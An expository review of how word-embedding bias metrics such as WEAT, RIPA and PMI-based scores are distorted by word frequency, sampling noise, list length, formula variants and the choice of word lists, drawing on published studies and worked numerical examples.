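Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, trained word2vec and GloVe on the English Wikipedia and calculated the per-word association for the whole vocabulary. Frequent words leaned male in both models, and rare words leaned female in GloVe. To test whether this pattern came from Wikipedia's content, they shuffled the words of the corpus and retrained the models, repeating this five times. Shuffling removes stereotypes from the text because which words occur together is then random. Frequent words still leaned male, with large effect sizes for words that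 occur about 10,000 times or more.

Word frequency is the only property left in shuffled text that could cause this. In this corpus, "he" occurs 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million times. *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* (2016) had warned that words of similar frequency end up closer together than their meanings justify.

A simple model shows how this affects bias scores. Suppose that one direction in the space reflects frequency, and that z is a word's position along it. The per-word association then contains an extra term:

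z(w) × (mean z of the male words − mean z of the female words)

If male words are more frequent than female words, the term is positive for frequent targets and negative for rare ones. For example, "manager" might have a z of 0.2 and a true association of 0.05 with men. In an early decade, the male words have a mean z of 0.50 and the female words 0.40, so "manager" scores 0.07. In a later decade, writers mention women more often, so the female mean rises to 0.48 and the score falls to 0.054. A historian would conclude that the stereotype had weakened by nearly a quarter, although the texts associate managers with men as strongly as before.

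Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, tested this by changing the frequency of one word. They randomly deleted sentences containing "he" from Wikipedia until it occurred a million, 100,000 or 10,000 times, while "she" stayed at over three million. Random deletion doesn't change what the remaining sentences say about men, so the scores should have stayed about the same. They didn't:

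- In GloVe, frequent words moved towards whichever pronoun was more frequent, and rare words towards the rarer one. With "he" rare enough, "war" and "battle" leaned female by more than "hostess" did, and "lioness" could look more male than "wrestler".
- In FastText, a method related to word2vec that also uses parts of words, every group of words leaned female once "he" was rare enough.
- In word2vec, the effect was limited mainly to frequent words.

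They found similar effects for "African" and "European" and for "rich" and "poor". In a separate test on shuffled text, cosines depended on frequency in all 78 combinations of training method and settings they tried.

These results weaken some of the evidence from the census comparison more than others. Frequency could explain why occupations lean male on average, and part of the movement towards women after 1950. It doesn't explain well why "nurse" scores as more female than "engineer", unless their frequencies happen to differ in the right way. Nor does it easily explain why particular traits moved towards Chinese surnames at the times we would expect from the surveys. Garg and colleagues checked that the vectors in each word list were about equally scattered in every decade, even though the words' counts rose. That is a sensible check on noise, but it doesn't show whether the lists moved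 along a frequency direction.

### Frequent words in BERT

Context-dependent models have a frequency problem too, but it can work in the opposite direction. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, compared BERT's cosines with human judgements of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. They counted a cosine above 0.8, the threshold that worked best on the training data, as "same meaning". In the most frequent tenth of the examples, people judged 54 per cent to have the same meaning, but only 25 per cent had a cosine above 0.8.

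Zhou and colleagues propose that this happens because a frequent word's vectors are more spread out. For each of 39,621 words, they took ten occurrences and measured the radius of the smallest sphere containing the vectors. The radius correlated at 0.62 with the logarithm of the word's frequency. When the vectors fill a larger region, fewer of them are close enough to any given vector to count as similar. Zhou and colleagues prove a version of this in two dimensions, so it remains a conjecture for BERT's 768.

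Frequent words still had lower cosines after the researchers controlled for the number of meanings. The effect also appeared between different words in a second dataset. If it carries over to bias tests, a more frequent "he" would have cosines that are too low, making targets look more female. In GloVe, the same imbalance makes frequent targets look more male. A single rule such as "frequent groups score too high" therefore won't correct both kinds of model.

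A simple correction for frequency is not enough within BERT either. Adding frequency to a regression that predicts human similarity ratings raised the explained variation from 44.3 to only 44.6 per cent. The survey *Word Embedding for Social Sciences* (2022) describes a different remedy as effective. This remedy reduces the vector length used in the cosine formula according to the word's frequency, which raises the cosines of frequent words.

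### Rare names and unpleasant words

Frequency can also produce a convincing but false finding about society. Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, studied 1.12 billion tweets from 214 metropolitan areas in the United States. They first trained a word2vec model on a mixed sample from all areas, then, for each area, continued training a copy on 500,000 of its tweets. They repeated this five times and averaged the results to reduce chance variation between samples and training runs. They used WEAT's undivided test statistic to measure how much more closely each area's model associated white names than Black names with pleasant words.

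The scores correlated with several measures of prejudice in the same areas, even after the researchers allowed for poverty, education, population and region. They then controlled for something simpler, the share of all name occurrences in an area's tweets that were Black names:

| Measure | No controls | Standard controls | Name frequency controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias (association test) | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
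| Explicit bias (stated feelings) | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Racial resentment | −0.19 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Opposition to affirmative action | −0.23 | −0.18 | −0.08 |
| Residential segregation | −0.19 | −0.12 | −0.12 |

None of the associations in the last column is statistically significant. The likely mechanism is that people use positive words more often than negative ones, and word2vec tends to place rare words near each other. Where few Black Americans live, Black names are rare in the tweets, so their vectors end up closer to unpleasant words. The negative correlations were already a reason to doubt the bias scores, because they implied that areas with more racial resentment had *less* biased text.

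Van Loon and colleagues conclude that name frequency explains every one of these correlations. This is convincing for implicit bias, which loses about three quarters of its correlation, but less so for segregation, where the figure is the same as with the standard controls. With 214 areas, a coefficient of 0.10 has a standard error of roughly 0.07, so a modest link with explicit bias also remains possible. If living near few Black people affects how people write about them, controlling for name frequency could also remove part of a real effect. Even so, the original correlations can't be cited as evidence that the score measures prejudice.

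Each area's model was trained on the same number of tweets, but equal corpus sizes don't solve the problem if the names differ in frequency.

The same mechanism could affect the historical results on ethnicity. Garg and colleagues found that words such as "barbaric" and "monstrous" became less associated with Asian surnames over the twentieth century. Attitudes surely changed, but if Asian surnames also became more common relative to white ones, a score that rates rare names as closer to unpleasant words would have fallen even without a change in attitudes.

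### Averages of few vectors

Small samples cause a different problem, which remains even if a model has no frequency direction at all. Green, Hobbs and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Distances in High Dimensional Spaces*, show that noise makes average vectors look further apart than they are. If two groups use a word in exactly the same way, the true distance between their average vectors for it is 0. But sampling error moves both averages in random directions, and a distance can't be negative, so the errors don't cancel. On average,

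measured squared distance = true squared distance + sum of the error variances in all dimensions

For two independent groups with n₁ and n₂ occurrences and the same total variance V per occurrence, the added part is V(1/n₁ + 1/n₂). For 1,000 occurrences, that is 0.004V if they are split equally and 0.011V, or 2.8 times as much, if they are split 900 to 100. With a million occurrences, both amounts are tiny but the ratio is the same. A majority and a minority can therefore look further apart than men and women just because the minority is smaller. Green and colleagues confirmed this with tweets containing "children", which they assigned to groups at random. The absolute error shrank as the sample grew from 200 to 10,000, but it remained larger for unequal groups than for equal ones.

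For each dimension, their correction subtracts the squared standard error from the squared difference. In an example from the paper, two vectors for "immigration", (−0.1, 1.2) and (0, 1), are 0.224 apart, a squared distance of 0.05. If the differences in the two dimensions had standard errors of 0.10 and 0.15, the corrected squared distance would be 0.05 − 0.01 − 0.0225 = 0.0175, and the corrected distance 0.13. The corrected squared distance can be negative, which Green and colleagues interpret as no difference. In simulations the correction was right on average, but individual estimates from small samples still varied widely.

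Cosines are harder to correct. Noise lengthens vectors without making their direction more accurate, so it pulls cosines towards 0. If noise adds a share q to an attribute word's squared length and is unrelated to the target, the measured cosine is roughly the true one divided by √(1 + q). For example, if an occupation has a true cosine of 0.30 with both male and female words, and q is 0.1 for the male words and 0.4 for the rarer female ones, the measured cosines are 0.286 and 0.254, a male lean of 0.032. In a corpus four times as large, with a quarter of the noise, the lean would be 0.010. Two corpora with identical content would then differ threefold in measured bias because one is longer. Green and colleagues suggest that errors of this kind may contribute to the frequency effects others have found.

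The group distance that SAME divides by is also a distance between averages, so a small corpus would tend to make it too large and the SAME score too small. Green and colleagues' correction could help, but it needs a variance for each vector. This variance is easy to get when every occurrence of a word has its own vector, and the method of Vallebueno and colleagues can supply it for GloVe, but an ordinary word2vec model doesn't provide it.

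### Matching frequency and corpus size

The easiest precaution is to choose attribute lists with similar frequencies. In the Wikipedia corpus, the eight male words that Valentini and colleagues used have a geometric mean frequency of about 870,000, and the eight female words about 280,000. Much of that gap comes from "his", which occurs 9.6 million times, and "hers", which occurs only 5,706 times, yet each has the same weight as any other word on its list. Dropping these two words reduces the ratio between the lists' mean frequencies from 3.1 to 1.3. However, "he" still occurs more than three times as often as "she", and lists that match in one decade may not match in another.

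Valentini and colleagues also suggest duplicating randomly chosen documents before training until the two groups occur equally often. Deleting documents that mention the more frequent group would also balance them, without duplicating any text. Both methods become difficult when each group has several words, since a document added for "girl" may also contain "he". For a comparison between corpora, the aim is for the attribute words to occur equally often in both, which is stricter than matching the total number of words.

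Recent comparisons tend to control for only part of this. Manoj and colleagues used the same number of samples for each style of Hindi text, but this doesn't equalize how often words for religions or castes occur in stories and in how-to articles. The Japanese study from 2025 redraws its word lists for each year, which doesn't correct for frequency either, because a change in the frequency of all female words would affect nearly every redrawn list. The same problem arises on a larger scale in comparisons across languages, such as *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language*, which uses 82 Wikipedia and 75 Common Crawl corpora.

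A more direct check is to train the same model on a shuffled copy of each corpus and calculate the same score, which shows how much bias frequency alone can produce. If the scores for two decades differ by 0.03 in both the real and the shuffled text, the difference isn't good evidence of a change in stereotypes. Subtracting the shuffled score may overcorrect, though, because frequency affects the vectors more when there is no meaning to learn. The check also takes time. Each GloVe model took Valentini and colleagues about two days to train on a desktop computer, with 100 iterations of about half an hour each.

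### Associations that should stay the same

Another way to check a comparison is to measure something that should not differ. Toney and Caliskan's ValNorm (2021) does this with valence, or how pleasant or unpleasant a word is. People in different periods and countries should broadly agree on the valence of ordinary words unrelated to social groups. If a model reproduces those associations in every corpus, a difference in social bias is more believable. If the scores for ordinary words also change, the models may not be comparable.

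*Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis* (2026) offers some support for the assumption behind this, though only from three European languages. It found that the direction from negative to positive words was largely shared across English, Polish and French, especially between English and Polish. The remaining differences involving French were hard to interpret, and many of the words concerned were plant names, technical terms and proper names.

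Charlesworth and colleagues' test with instruments and weapons was a control of this kind. But a control can miss an error that affects only words outside it. In the Twitter study, flowers and insects might have scored the same in all 214 areas while the scores for Black names rose and fell with the number of Black residents. A better control there would compare neutral words as rare as the Black names in each area with neutral words as common as the white names. Any difference in pleasantness between the two sets would come mostly from frequency.

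### Counting words instead of comparing vectors

Researchers who only want to describe a text can avoid vectors altogether. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, propose a score based on pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which measures how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance. For a target word w and attribute lists A and B,

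bias = PMI(w, A) − PMI(w, B) = log [ p(w | A) / p(w | B) ]

Here p(w | A) is the probability of finding w among the words near a word from list A, for example within ten words of it. The frequency of w cancels, and dividing by the total number of words near each list corrects for one group being mentioned more often. The score is also easy to interpret. In Wikipedia, "nurse" scored 1.32 with female words as list A, so it was 3.7 times as likely to occur near a female word as near a male one.

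The score has an approximate standard error of √(1/a + 1/b), where a and b are the number of times w occurs near each list. Suppose "nurse" makes up 400 of the one million words near female words, and 300 of the three million near male words. The ratio is 4, its logarithm is 1.39 and the standard error is 0.076, which gives a 95 per cent interval of 3.4 to 4.6 for the ratio. If the ratio in a later corpus is 3, with a standard error of 0.08 for its logarithm, the difference between the logarithms is 0.29, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.07 to 0.50, so the association has probably weakened. The calculation assumes that occurrences are independent, but one long article about a nurse can supply dozens of them, so the true uncertainty is larger.

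The simpler score lost little accuracy in tests against census data. For occupations, it correlated with women's share of the workforce at 0.69, compared with 0.71 for both word2vec and GloVe. For first names that both sexes use, the figures were 0.78 and 0.75. In shuffled text, the score did not clearly depend on word frequency, although it was skewed slightly male at all frequencies.

PMI counts only direct co-occurrence, so it misses indirect evidence. Word embeddings can connect "nurse" with women because both occur near words like "caring", even if "nurse" and "she" seldom appear together. With PMI, the analyst has to add synonyms and other word forms to the lists by hand. PMI scores are also noisy for rare words because the counts are small, which is a serious limitation for a single decade of old newspapers or a small collection of letters.

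Co-occurrence counts also don't show who a word refers to. *Sexist textbooks*, an analysis of 1,255 books from 34 countries, gives the example "he went to the doctor", which counts as a link between men and doctors whatever the doctor's gender. The study uses both co-occurrence counts and word2vec, which would suit most comparisons of corpora. If a stereotype fades in the vectors but not in the counts, the cause may be a change in word frequency or in indirect associations. Training on shuffled text can help distinguish the two.

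## Comparing word lists: which words, how many, and which formula

Two people can test the same model and report different amounts of gender bias because they used different words, list lengths or versions of the formula. Matching two corpora for size and word frequency doesn't solve this problem.

### How list length changes the scale

Suppose that every word in target list X has a higher association than every word in list Y, so the lists are perfectly separated. The effect size d is then lowest when one word in X scores far above the rest and all the others are practically equal. With m words in each list, give that one word a score of 1 and the others 0. The means then differ by 1/m, the standard deviation over all 2m words is √(2m − 1)/(2m), and

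d = 2/√(2m − 1)

| Words per list | Lowest d for separated lists | Highest d, dividing by n | Highest d, dividing by n − 1 | d needed for p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.15 | 2 | 1.73 | – |
| 6 | 0.60 | 2 | 1.91 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.52 | 2 | 1.94 | 0.85 |
| 25 | 0.29 | 2 | 1.98 | 0.47 |

(The last column treats the one-sided permutation test as a t-test. For the maths–arts test of 2017, with eight words per list and a d of 1.06, this approximation gives a p-value of 0.017, and Caliskan and colleagues reported 0.018.)

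The formula for the lowest d possible under complete separation also gives the exact standard deviation of d when the same words are regrouped at random. With eight words per list, a d of 0.52 could therefore reflect complete separation or chance. A d of 0.6 has a p-value of about 0.13 with eight words per list and 0.02 with 25. List length mainly affects how noisy d is, so a short and a long list drawn from the same pool of words should give similar scores on average. But a single pair of scores from lists of different lengths can easily differ by several tenths by chance.

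Lists of unequal length also change the maximum. With m words in one list and n − m in the other, the highest possible d is

n/√(m(n − m))

The largest possible d for lists of five and 20 words is 2.5. Unequal list sizes also raise scores below the maximum. In the occupation example, the two lists had means 0.16 apart and a typical spread within each list of 0.032, which gave a d of 1.86. With the same gap and spread but lists of five and 20 words, d would be 2.24. Dropping a few words from one list because a model lacks them therefore changes the scale slightly.

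### Formulas in papers and software

Published formulas often leave out details that affect the result. *FairLangProc* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2025), which describes a Python package for measuring bias, defines the effect size as a difference of means divided by "std", without specifying whether the standard deviation divides by n or n − 1. The package depends on both NumPy, which divides by n by default, and PyTorch, which divides by n − 1. For the five-word lists in the paper's example, the choice changes the effect size by 5 per cent.

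Their example also treats male and female words as the targets, and maths and arts words as the attributes. Caliskan and colleagues did the reverse in their maths–arts test. Swapping the roles leaves the numerator of d unchanged, because it combines the same cosines either way, but the standard deviation then covers different words. Suppose that four subjects have these cosines:

| Word | With "he" and with "man" | With "she" and with "woman" |
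|---|---|---|
| algebra | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| geometry | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| poetry | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| dance | 0.25 | 0.35 |

With the subjects as targets, their associations are 0.10, 0.02, −0.02 and −0.10, and d is 1.66. With the gender words as targets, "he" and "man" both score 0.06, "she" and "woman" both score −0.06, and d is 2. A reader who saw only the two effect sizes might think that one model was more biased than another, although both values came from the same 16 cosines.

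Papers also use the name "WEAT" for different formulas. In *WEFE*, Badilla, Bravo-Marquez and Pérez (2020) introduced a framework that ranks models using several bias scores. They use "WEAT" for the undivided test statistic, a difference between two sums, and list the effect size separately. For a given average gap between the lists, this statistic grows with the number of words. If the gap is 0.05, the statistic is 0.4 with eight words per list and 1.0 with 20. If the lists differ in length, the statistic can be above zero even when their average associations are equal. For example, if all 30 words have an association of 0.05, and 20 of them are in one list and 10 in the other, the statistic is 0.5. Badilla, Bravo-Marquez and colleagues (2025), in *WEFE*, report more than 42,000 downloads of the software, so this convention may be common in published results.

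The formula that Manoj and colleagues print for their Hindi scores may mix the two versions by dividing a difference of sums, rather than means, by the standard deviation. With 18 to 20 words per list, that would make d 18 to 20 times too large, but their highest published score for religion is 1.73, which makes sense only with a difference of means. For religion in the source web pages, for example, they report an undivided score of 1.35 and a d of 1.43. If 1.35 is a sum over 19 words, the average gap is 0.07 and the standard deviation is 0.05, which is ordinary. Dividing 1.35 directly would require a standard deviation of 0.94, which is implausibly large. The mistake, if there is one, is probably only in the printed formula, but anyone who reimplemented it from the paper would get scores that can't be compared with the published ones.

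### Choosing attribute words to get a result

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, showed how far a choice of attribute words can steer WEAT. They compared "door" with "curtain", using one target word and one attribute word per list:

| Attribute words | Undivided difference | d | p | Their reading of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| masculine, feminine | 0.021 | 2 | 0 | "door" is more male |
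| girlish, boyish | −0.042 | −2 | 0.5 | inconclusive |
| woman, man | 0.071 | 2 | 0 | "door" is more female |

With one word per target list, d is always 2 or −2, however small the difference. For "dog" and "cat" with "womanly" and "manly", a difference of 0.001 was enough for a d of 2. (These values assume division by n. With n − 1, every result would be 1.41 or −1.41.)

The p-values make the demonstration look stronger than it is. It uses only two target words, which a competent analyst would be unlikely to do with WEAT. Two words allow only two splits, so the printed formula can give a p-value of only 0 or 0.5. If ties were counted, a p-value of 0 would become 0.5, so no result could be significant. The "inconclusive" result comes from the order of the attribute words. Putting "boyish" before "girlish" would give a d of 2 and a p-value of 0.

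The change of direction is more troubling, because "masculine" and "man" seem equally reasonable as male words. With longer lists, an analyst's choice of words has less effect on the result, but it still matters. Suppose that the difference between "door" and "curtain" averages 0 over 20 plausible gender pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The eight pairs with the highest differences would average about 0.046, and the eight with the lowest about −0.046, so an analyst could support either conclusion by choosing pairs. Using lists from earlier research prevents this only if the analyst doesn't choose among those lists in the same way.

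### RIPA

Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed an alternative, the relational inner product association, or RIPA. For a target word w and one pair of attribute words x and y,

RIPA = w · (x − y) / ‖x − y‖

Unlike the per-word association, RIPA uses the original word vectors instead of scaling each to length 1. Suppose a target word's vector has length 5 and a dot product of 2 with the vectors for both "he" and "she", whose lengths are 4 and 5. The cosines are 0.10 and 0.08, so the per-word association is 0.02 toward male, but RIPA is 0 because the dot products are equal. In word2vec and GloVe, a vector's length depends partly on the word's frequency, so cosine can produce a gender association that is absent from the co-occurrence counts.

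RIPA also has a clear interpretation in terms of the text. If a word2vec model reproduced its co-occurrence statistics perfectly, RIPA would be proportional to log[p(w | x)/p(w | y)], the same log ratio as in the PMI score. Real models don't reproduce these statistics perfectly, which allowed Ethayarajh and colleagues to compare the lean in a Wikipedia corpus with the lean in the vectors:

| Words | Average lean in the corpus | Average lean in the vectors |
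|---|---|---|
| 164 words from gender-appropriate analogies, such as "queen" | 0.231 | 0.522 |
| 68 words from stereotyped analogies, such as "nurse" | 0.253 | 0.450 |
| 200 other words, such as "speed" | 0.125 | 0.119 |

Training nearly doubled the lean of the stereotyped words but left the other words almost unchanged on average. The gap between a list of stereotyped jobs and a list of ordinary nouns is therefore much larger in the vectors than in the text. Exactly how much larger is uncertain because the corpus figures depend on two constants the researchers had to set.

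RIPA can't simply replace cosine scores for comparing models. A word's score can range from minus the length of its vector to plus that length, so doubling the length of a model's vectors would double its scores. Ethayarajh and colleagues claim that RIPA is robust to the choice of word pair as long as the pairs have roughly the same difference vector. They predicted that using "king" and "queen" instead of "man" and "woman" would have a negligible effect, but this turned out to be wrong.

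### Ten word pairs and 320 professions

Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, made this substitution in the Google News model. The change reversed the RIPA direction of 91 out of 320 professions (28 per cent). They then scored all the professions with each of ten standard pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father". They used the per-word association, RIPA and a neighbourhood score, which counts how many of a word's 100 nearest neighbours lean towards each gender.

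Across the ten pairs, kappa for agreement on direction was 0.45 for the per-word association, 0.42 for RIPA and 0.29 for the neighbourhood score. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Under each of the first two scores, only about a quarter of professions kept the same direction with every pair. RIPA scored "surgeon" as male with "she" and "he" but as female with "woman" and "man". When the pair was fixed, RIPA and the per-word association agreed much better (0.83), so the choice of words mattered more than the choice between these two formulas.

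Small changes in a word's form also affected the results. With "she" and "he", the per-word association classified "surgeon" as male and "surgeons" as female. Capitalizing "gal" and "guy" left almost no agreement with the original pair (0.03), perhaps because "Gal" and "Guy" are also names. "She" and "he" correctly classified 20 of 26 animal words with a definite gender, such as "lioness" and "rooster". Agreement was much weaker for 58 words describing stereotypically male or female traits, with an average kappa of 0.17.

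Some of these reversals are harmless, since a score near 0 can change sign after a tiny change. Zhang and colleagues therefore also counted changes larger than one standard deviation of the scores of ordinary words. For the per-word association, 69 per cent of the changes from one pair to another exceeded this threshold, whereas two unrelated scores drawn from the same normal distribution would differ that much only 48 per cent of the time. The scores of professions evidently vary more than those of ordinary words, which makes the threshold rather easy to cross, but not all the reversals can be harmless.

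Sign changes are so common because the bias directions from different word pairs are far apart. The difference vectors of the ten pairs had an average cosine of 0.5 with one another, which is very high for word vectors but still means an angle of 60 degrees. If target words pointed evenly in all directions, the share that changed sign between two bias directions would be the angle between them divided by 180 degrees, which is a third for an angle of 60 degrees. To keep this share below 5 per cent, the directions would have to be within 9 degrees of each other.

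Averaging over several pairs helps. If any two difference vectors have the same length and a cosine of r, the directions from two separate lists of k pairs have a cosine of kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). With r = 0.5, this gives:

| Pairs per list | Cosine between the two lists' directions | Words that change sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 33% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 20% |
| 8 | 0.89 | 15% |
| 25 | 0.96 | 9% |

So the results for single pairs exaggerate the problem for lists of eight or more words. But the table describes a model in which the pairs agree fairly well. If the cosine between pairs were only 0.1, two lists of 25 pairs would still disagree about 24 per cent of words. Agreement may be this weak in BERT, where Schröder and colleagues found little in common between 25 gender pairs.

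### Where published lists come from

Many researchers borrow their word lists from earlier work. For *Bad Seeds* (2021), Antoniak and Mimno collected 178 word lists from 18 highly cited papers on bias. Seven of the papers reused lists from earlier bias research, and six borrowed from the social sciences. Others took words from the corpus itself, census data, dictionaries or crowd workers. Some lists appeared only in program code, and in several cases Antoniak and Mimno couldn't tell which list belonged to which experiment.

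Some lists include words that build in part of the result being tested. One list for domestic work includes "mom" and "mum". If six other words on such a list had an average female lean of 0.03 and these two each had a lean of 0.30, the whole list would average about 0.10, more than three times the average for the housework words alone. The list of unpleasant words from the 2017 paper includes "poverty", "jail" and "cancer", which some texts may mention more often in connection with particular groups for factual reasons. A list for ugliness includes "fat" and "wrinkled", so it could raise the score of a group associated with old age even if the text never describes that group as ugly.

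Lists meant to represent two groups can also be nearly the same. Antoniak and Mimno ranked a model's vocabulary along the direction between two lists and measured how far apart the lists' average ranks were, on a scale from 0 to 1. Career and family words scored 0.93, but lists of Black and white Americans' surnames scored 0.05, partly because both contain "Harris" and "Robinson". A bias score based on these surnames would mostly measure noise, which SAME would magnify.

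To test how the choice of word list affects a comparison between corpora, researchers trained word2vec on Goodreads reviews of romance novels and on reviews of history and biography, then measured how close six published lists of female words were to unpleasant words. The lists gave similar results for romance but very different ones for history and biography, so the apparent gap between the genres depended on the list. One of the six contains words like "baker", "nanny" and "socialite", which reflect stereotypes about women more than they refer to women in general. It would be reasonable to leave that list out, but a researcher who used only that list would have no sign that the result depended on it.

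The Direct Bias has an extra weakness because its principal component analysis depends on how the words are paired. When Antoniak and Mimno shuffled the pairs, matching words like "she" with the wrong male words, the dominant gender component disappeared. For words about social class, shuffling instead produced a component that explained more of the variation than the one from the original pairs. Scores based on list averages, such as WEAT and two-group SAME, avoid this problem.

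### Retrained models, formulas and words

Training also involves chance, because the program starts from random numbers. In *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021) used word2vec and GloVe to train models on two Reddit forums and a collection of Wikipedia articles. For each of the six combinations of method and corpus, they trained 32 models that differed only in their starting numbers. They scored words with 23 gender pairs and the three formulas that Zhang and colleagues had tested.

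Most words had acceptable reliability across the retrained models, with an intraclass correlation above 0.6 (1 means perfect consistency). Rare words were less reliable. In word2vec models trained on Wikipedia, 0.1 per cent of the whole vocabulary fell below 0.5, ten times the share among 10,000 common words.

This is reassuring, but the correlation only compares, for each word, the variation between gender pairs with the variation between training runs. It doesn't measure how much the word's average score changes between models. If a word's score has a standard deviation of 0.09 across pairs and 0.03 across runs, the reliability is 0.90. If both standard deviations are 0.03, it is 0.50. Disagreement between pairs therefore makes a word look more reliable. To compare two models, a researcher needs the variation between runs in the units of the score, which a few retrained models would provide.

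The three formulas generally had low consistency with one another, but their scores for target words correlated strongly. The per-word association correlated at 0.92 with RIPA and 0.90 with the neighbourhood score, and those two correlated at 0.84 with each other. The two results probably reflect different kinds of agreement. Consistency for "nurse" depends on whether the formulas agree about which gender pairs make that word look most female. The correlations appear to compare different words, so they are more relevant to someone ranking occupations. The training method explained 43 per cent of the variation in consistency, so formulas that agree in GloVe may not agree in word2vec.

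Du and colleagues also tested six of the eight-word lists from the 2017 paper for internal consistency, using Cronbach's alpha. Alpha is higher when the bias scores of the words on a list rise and fall together as the gender pair changes. Most of the lists reached the usual threshold of 0.7. But alpha also rises with the number of items, and eight words can reach 0.7 with an average correlation of only 0.23 between them. For the 23 gender pairs, an average correlation of 0.09 is enough, so the set can pass the test even though individual pairs often disagree.

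Alpha ignores constant differences between words as well. If "algebra" leaned male by 0.05 on average and "geometry" leaned female by 0.05, but their scores rose and fell by the same amounts from pair to pair, the two would count as perfectly consistent. Alpha also depends on the corpus. The maths list had high alphas in a forum about science but low and very variable ones in a forum about history, so comparing the two forums' "maths bias" would compare a fairly coherent set of words with a loose one.

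### Testing a list before using it

*Bias Silhouette Analysis* (Spliethöver and Wachsmuth, 2021) presents a procedure for checking word lists. It starts with a few random words from a list, adds more in steps until the list is complete, and recalculates the bias score at each step. After 100 repetitions, the gap between the highest and lowest scores at each length shows how much the score depends on which words are used. A narrow gap gives a robustness score near 1.

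They applied this to GloVe, as a biased model, and to Numberbatch, whose developers had debiased its vectors. For WEAT, robustness ranged from 0.67 for religious group words in Numberbatch to 0.98 for positive and negative words in GloVe's ethnicity test. Length alone didn't guarantee robustness, since lists with 6,484 positive and negative words were generally little more robust than lists with 290 professions.

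All the shorter lists are drawn from the full list, so their scores must converge on the full list's score as words are added. The procedure therefore shows how scores change when a model lacks some of the words, which is useful for small corpora, but it doesn't test whether another researcher's list would give the same result. A score can also be robust because it is insensitive. The Embedding Coherence Test, another cosine-based measure, was the most robust overall but the worst at distinguishing the two models.

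Spliethöver and Wachsmuth measured that ability with an accuracy score, where 0.5 means no difference between the biased and the debiased model and 1 is the maximum. WEAT scored about 0.60 for gender and ethnicity and 0.54 for religion. These scores correspond to average effect-size differences of only about 0.4 and 0.16, respectively. Either WEAT misses much of the difference between the models, or they differ less than expected. Nobody knows the models' true levels of bias, so the experiment can't show which is true.

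### Ranking models over many lists

If any single word list is unreliable, one remedy is to use many. Badilla and colleagues ran 25 tests (seven for gender, nine for ethnicity and nine for religion) on seven models. For each topic, they averaged the absolute scores and ranked the models from least to most biased. They did this with four scores: the undivided WEAT statistic, the effect size, the distance score that Garg and colleagues used, and a classifier score. To compute the classifier score, they trained a classifier to separate two sets of attribute words, such as positive and negative ones, and measured how unevenly it rated words for different groups.

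Ranking avoids the problem of different units, but the averages still can't show whether a model is more biased about one topic than another:

| Score | Models scoring higher for religion | Models scoring higher for gender |
|---|---|---|
| Undivided WEAT | 7 | 0 |
| Effect size d | 1 | 6 |
| Distance score | 7 | 0 |
| Classifier score | 4 | 3 |

For the Google News model, the undivided WEAT statistic is higher for religion (1.04) than for gender (0.90), but the effect size is higher for gender (0.82) than for religion (0.19). The word lists differ in length and in how varied their words are, so none of these results is good evidence about the model's biases.

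Rankings of models on the same topic have a better chance of agreeing, since every model faces the same words. The published ranks give these correlations:

| Scores compared | Gender | Ethnicity | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undivided WEAT and effect size | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Undivided WEAT and distance | 0.61 | 0.32 | −0.25 |
| Undivided WEAT and classifier | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Effect size and distance | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
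| Effect size and classifier | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Distance and classifier | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.27 |

Badilla and colleagues describe the correlations for gender as high and those for the other topics as lower. With seven models, a rank correlation must reach 0.79 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. Two of the six correlations reach that level for gender, one for ethnicity and none for religion. The undivided statistic and the effect size also share most of their formula, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

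A stable ranking can be misleading too. The distance score ranks the seven models in the same order for gender and ethnicity, and for religion it only swaps two neighbouring models. The gender-debiased version of the Google News model comes first every time. Its distance score for religion is 0.03, compared with 0.20 for the original model, although the debiasing targeted gender and the effect size for religion stays at 0.19. Shorter vectors are the likely cause, because this version of the distance score doesn't scale vectors to length 1, so shortening every vector lowers the score in proportion. The ranking may therefore reflect vector length as much as bias.

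## Whether the scores predict how systems behave

If several scores rank the same models differently, comparing the scores with one another can't show which ranking is right. The rankings can, however, be checked against the behaviour of systems built on the embeddings. Someone choosing between two models wants to know whether a system built on the higher-scoring one will treat people less equally. Researchers call this unequal treatment downstream bias.

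### Raising and lowering bias on purpose

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) found that research on debiasing relied on a link between bias scores and system behaviour that nobody had confirmed. To test it, they trained word2vec and FastText embeddings on Wikipedia and on tweets, and varied the amount of bias in two ways. Before training, they deleted some sentences that fitted a stereotype, such as "She was a talented housekeeper", to lower the bias, or some that contradicted one to raise it. After training, they moved the vectors for "she" and "housekeeper" apart and those for "she" and "analyst" closer together to lower the bias, or did the reverse to raise it.

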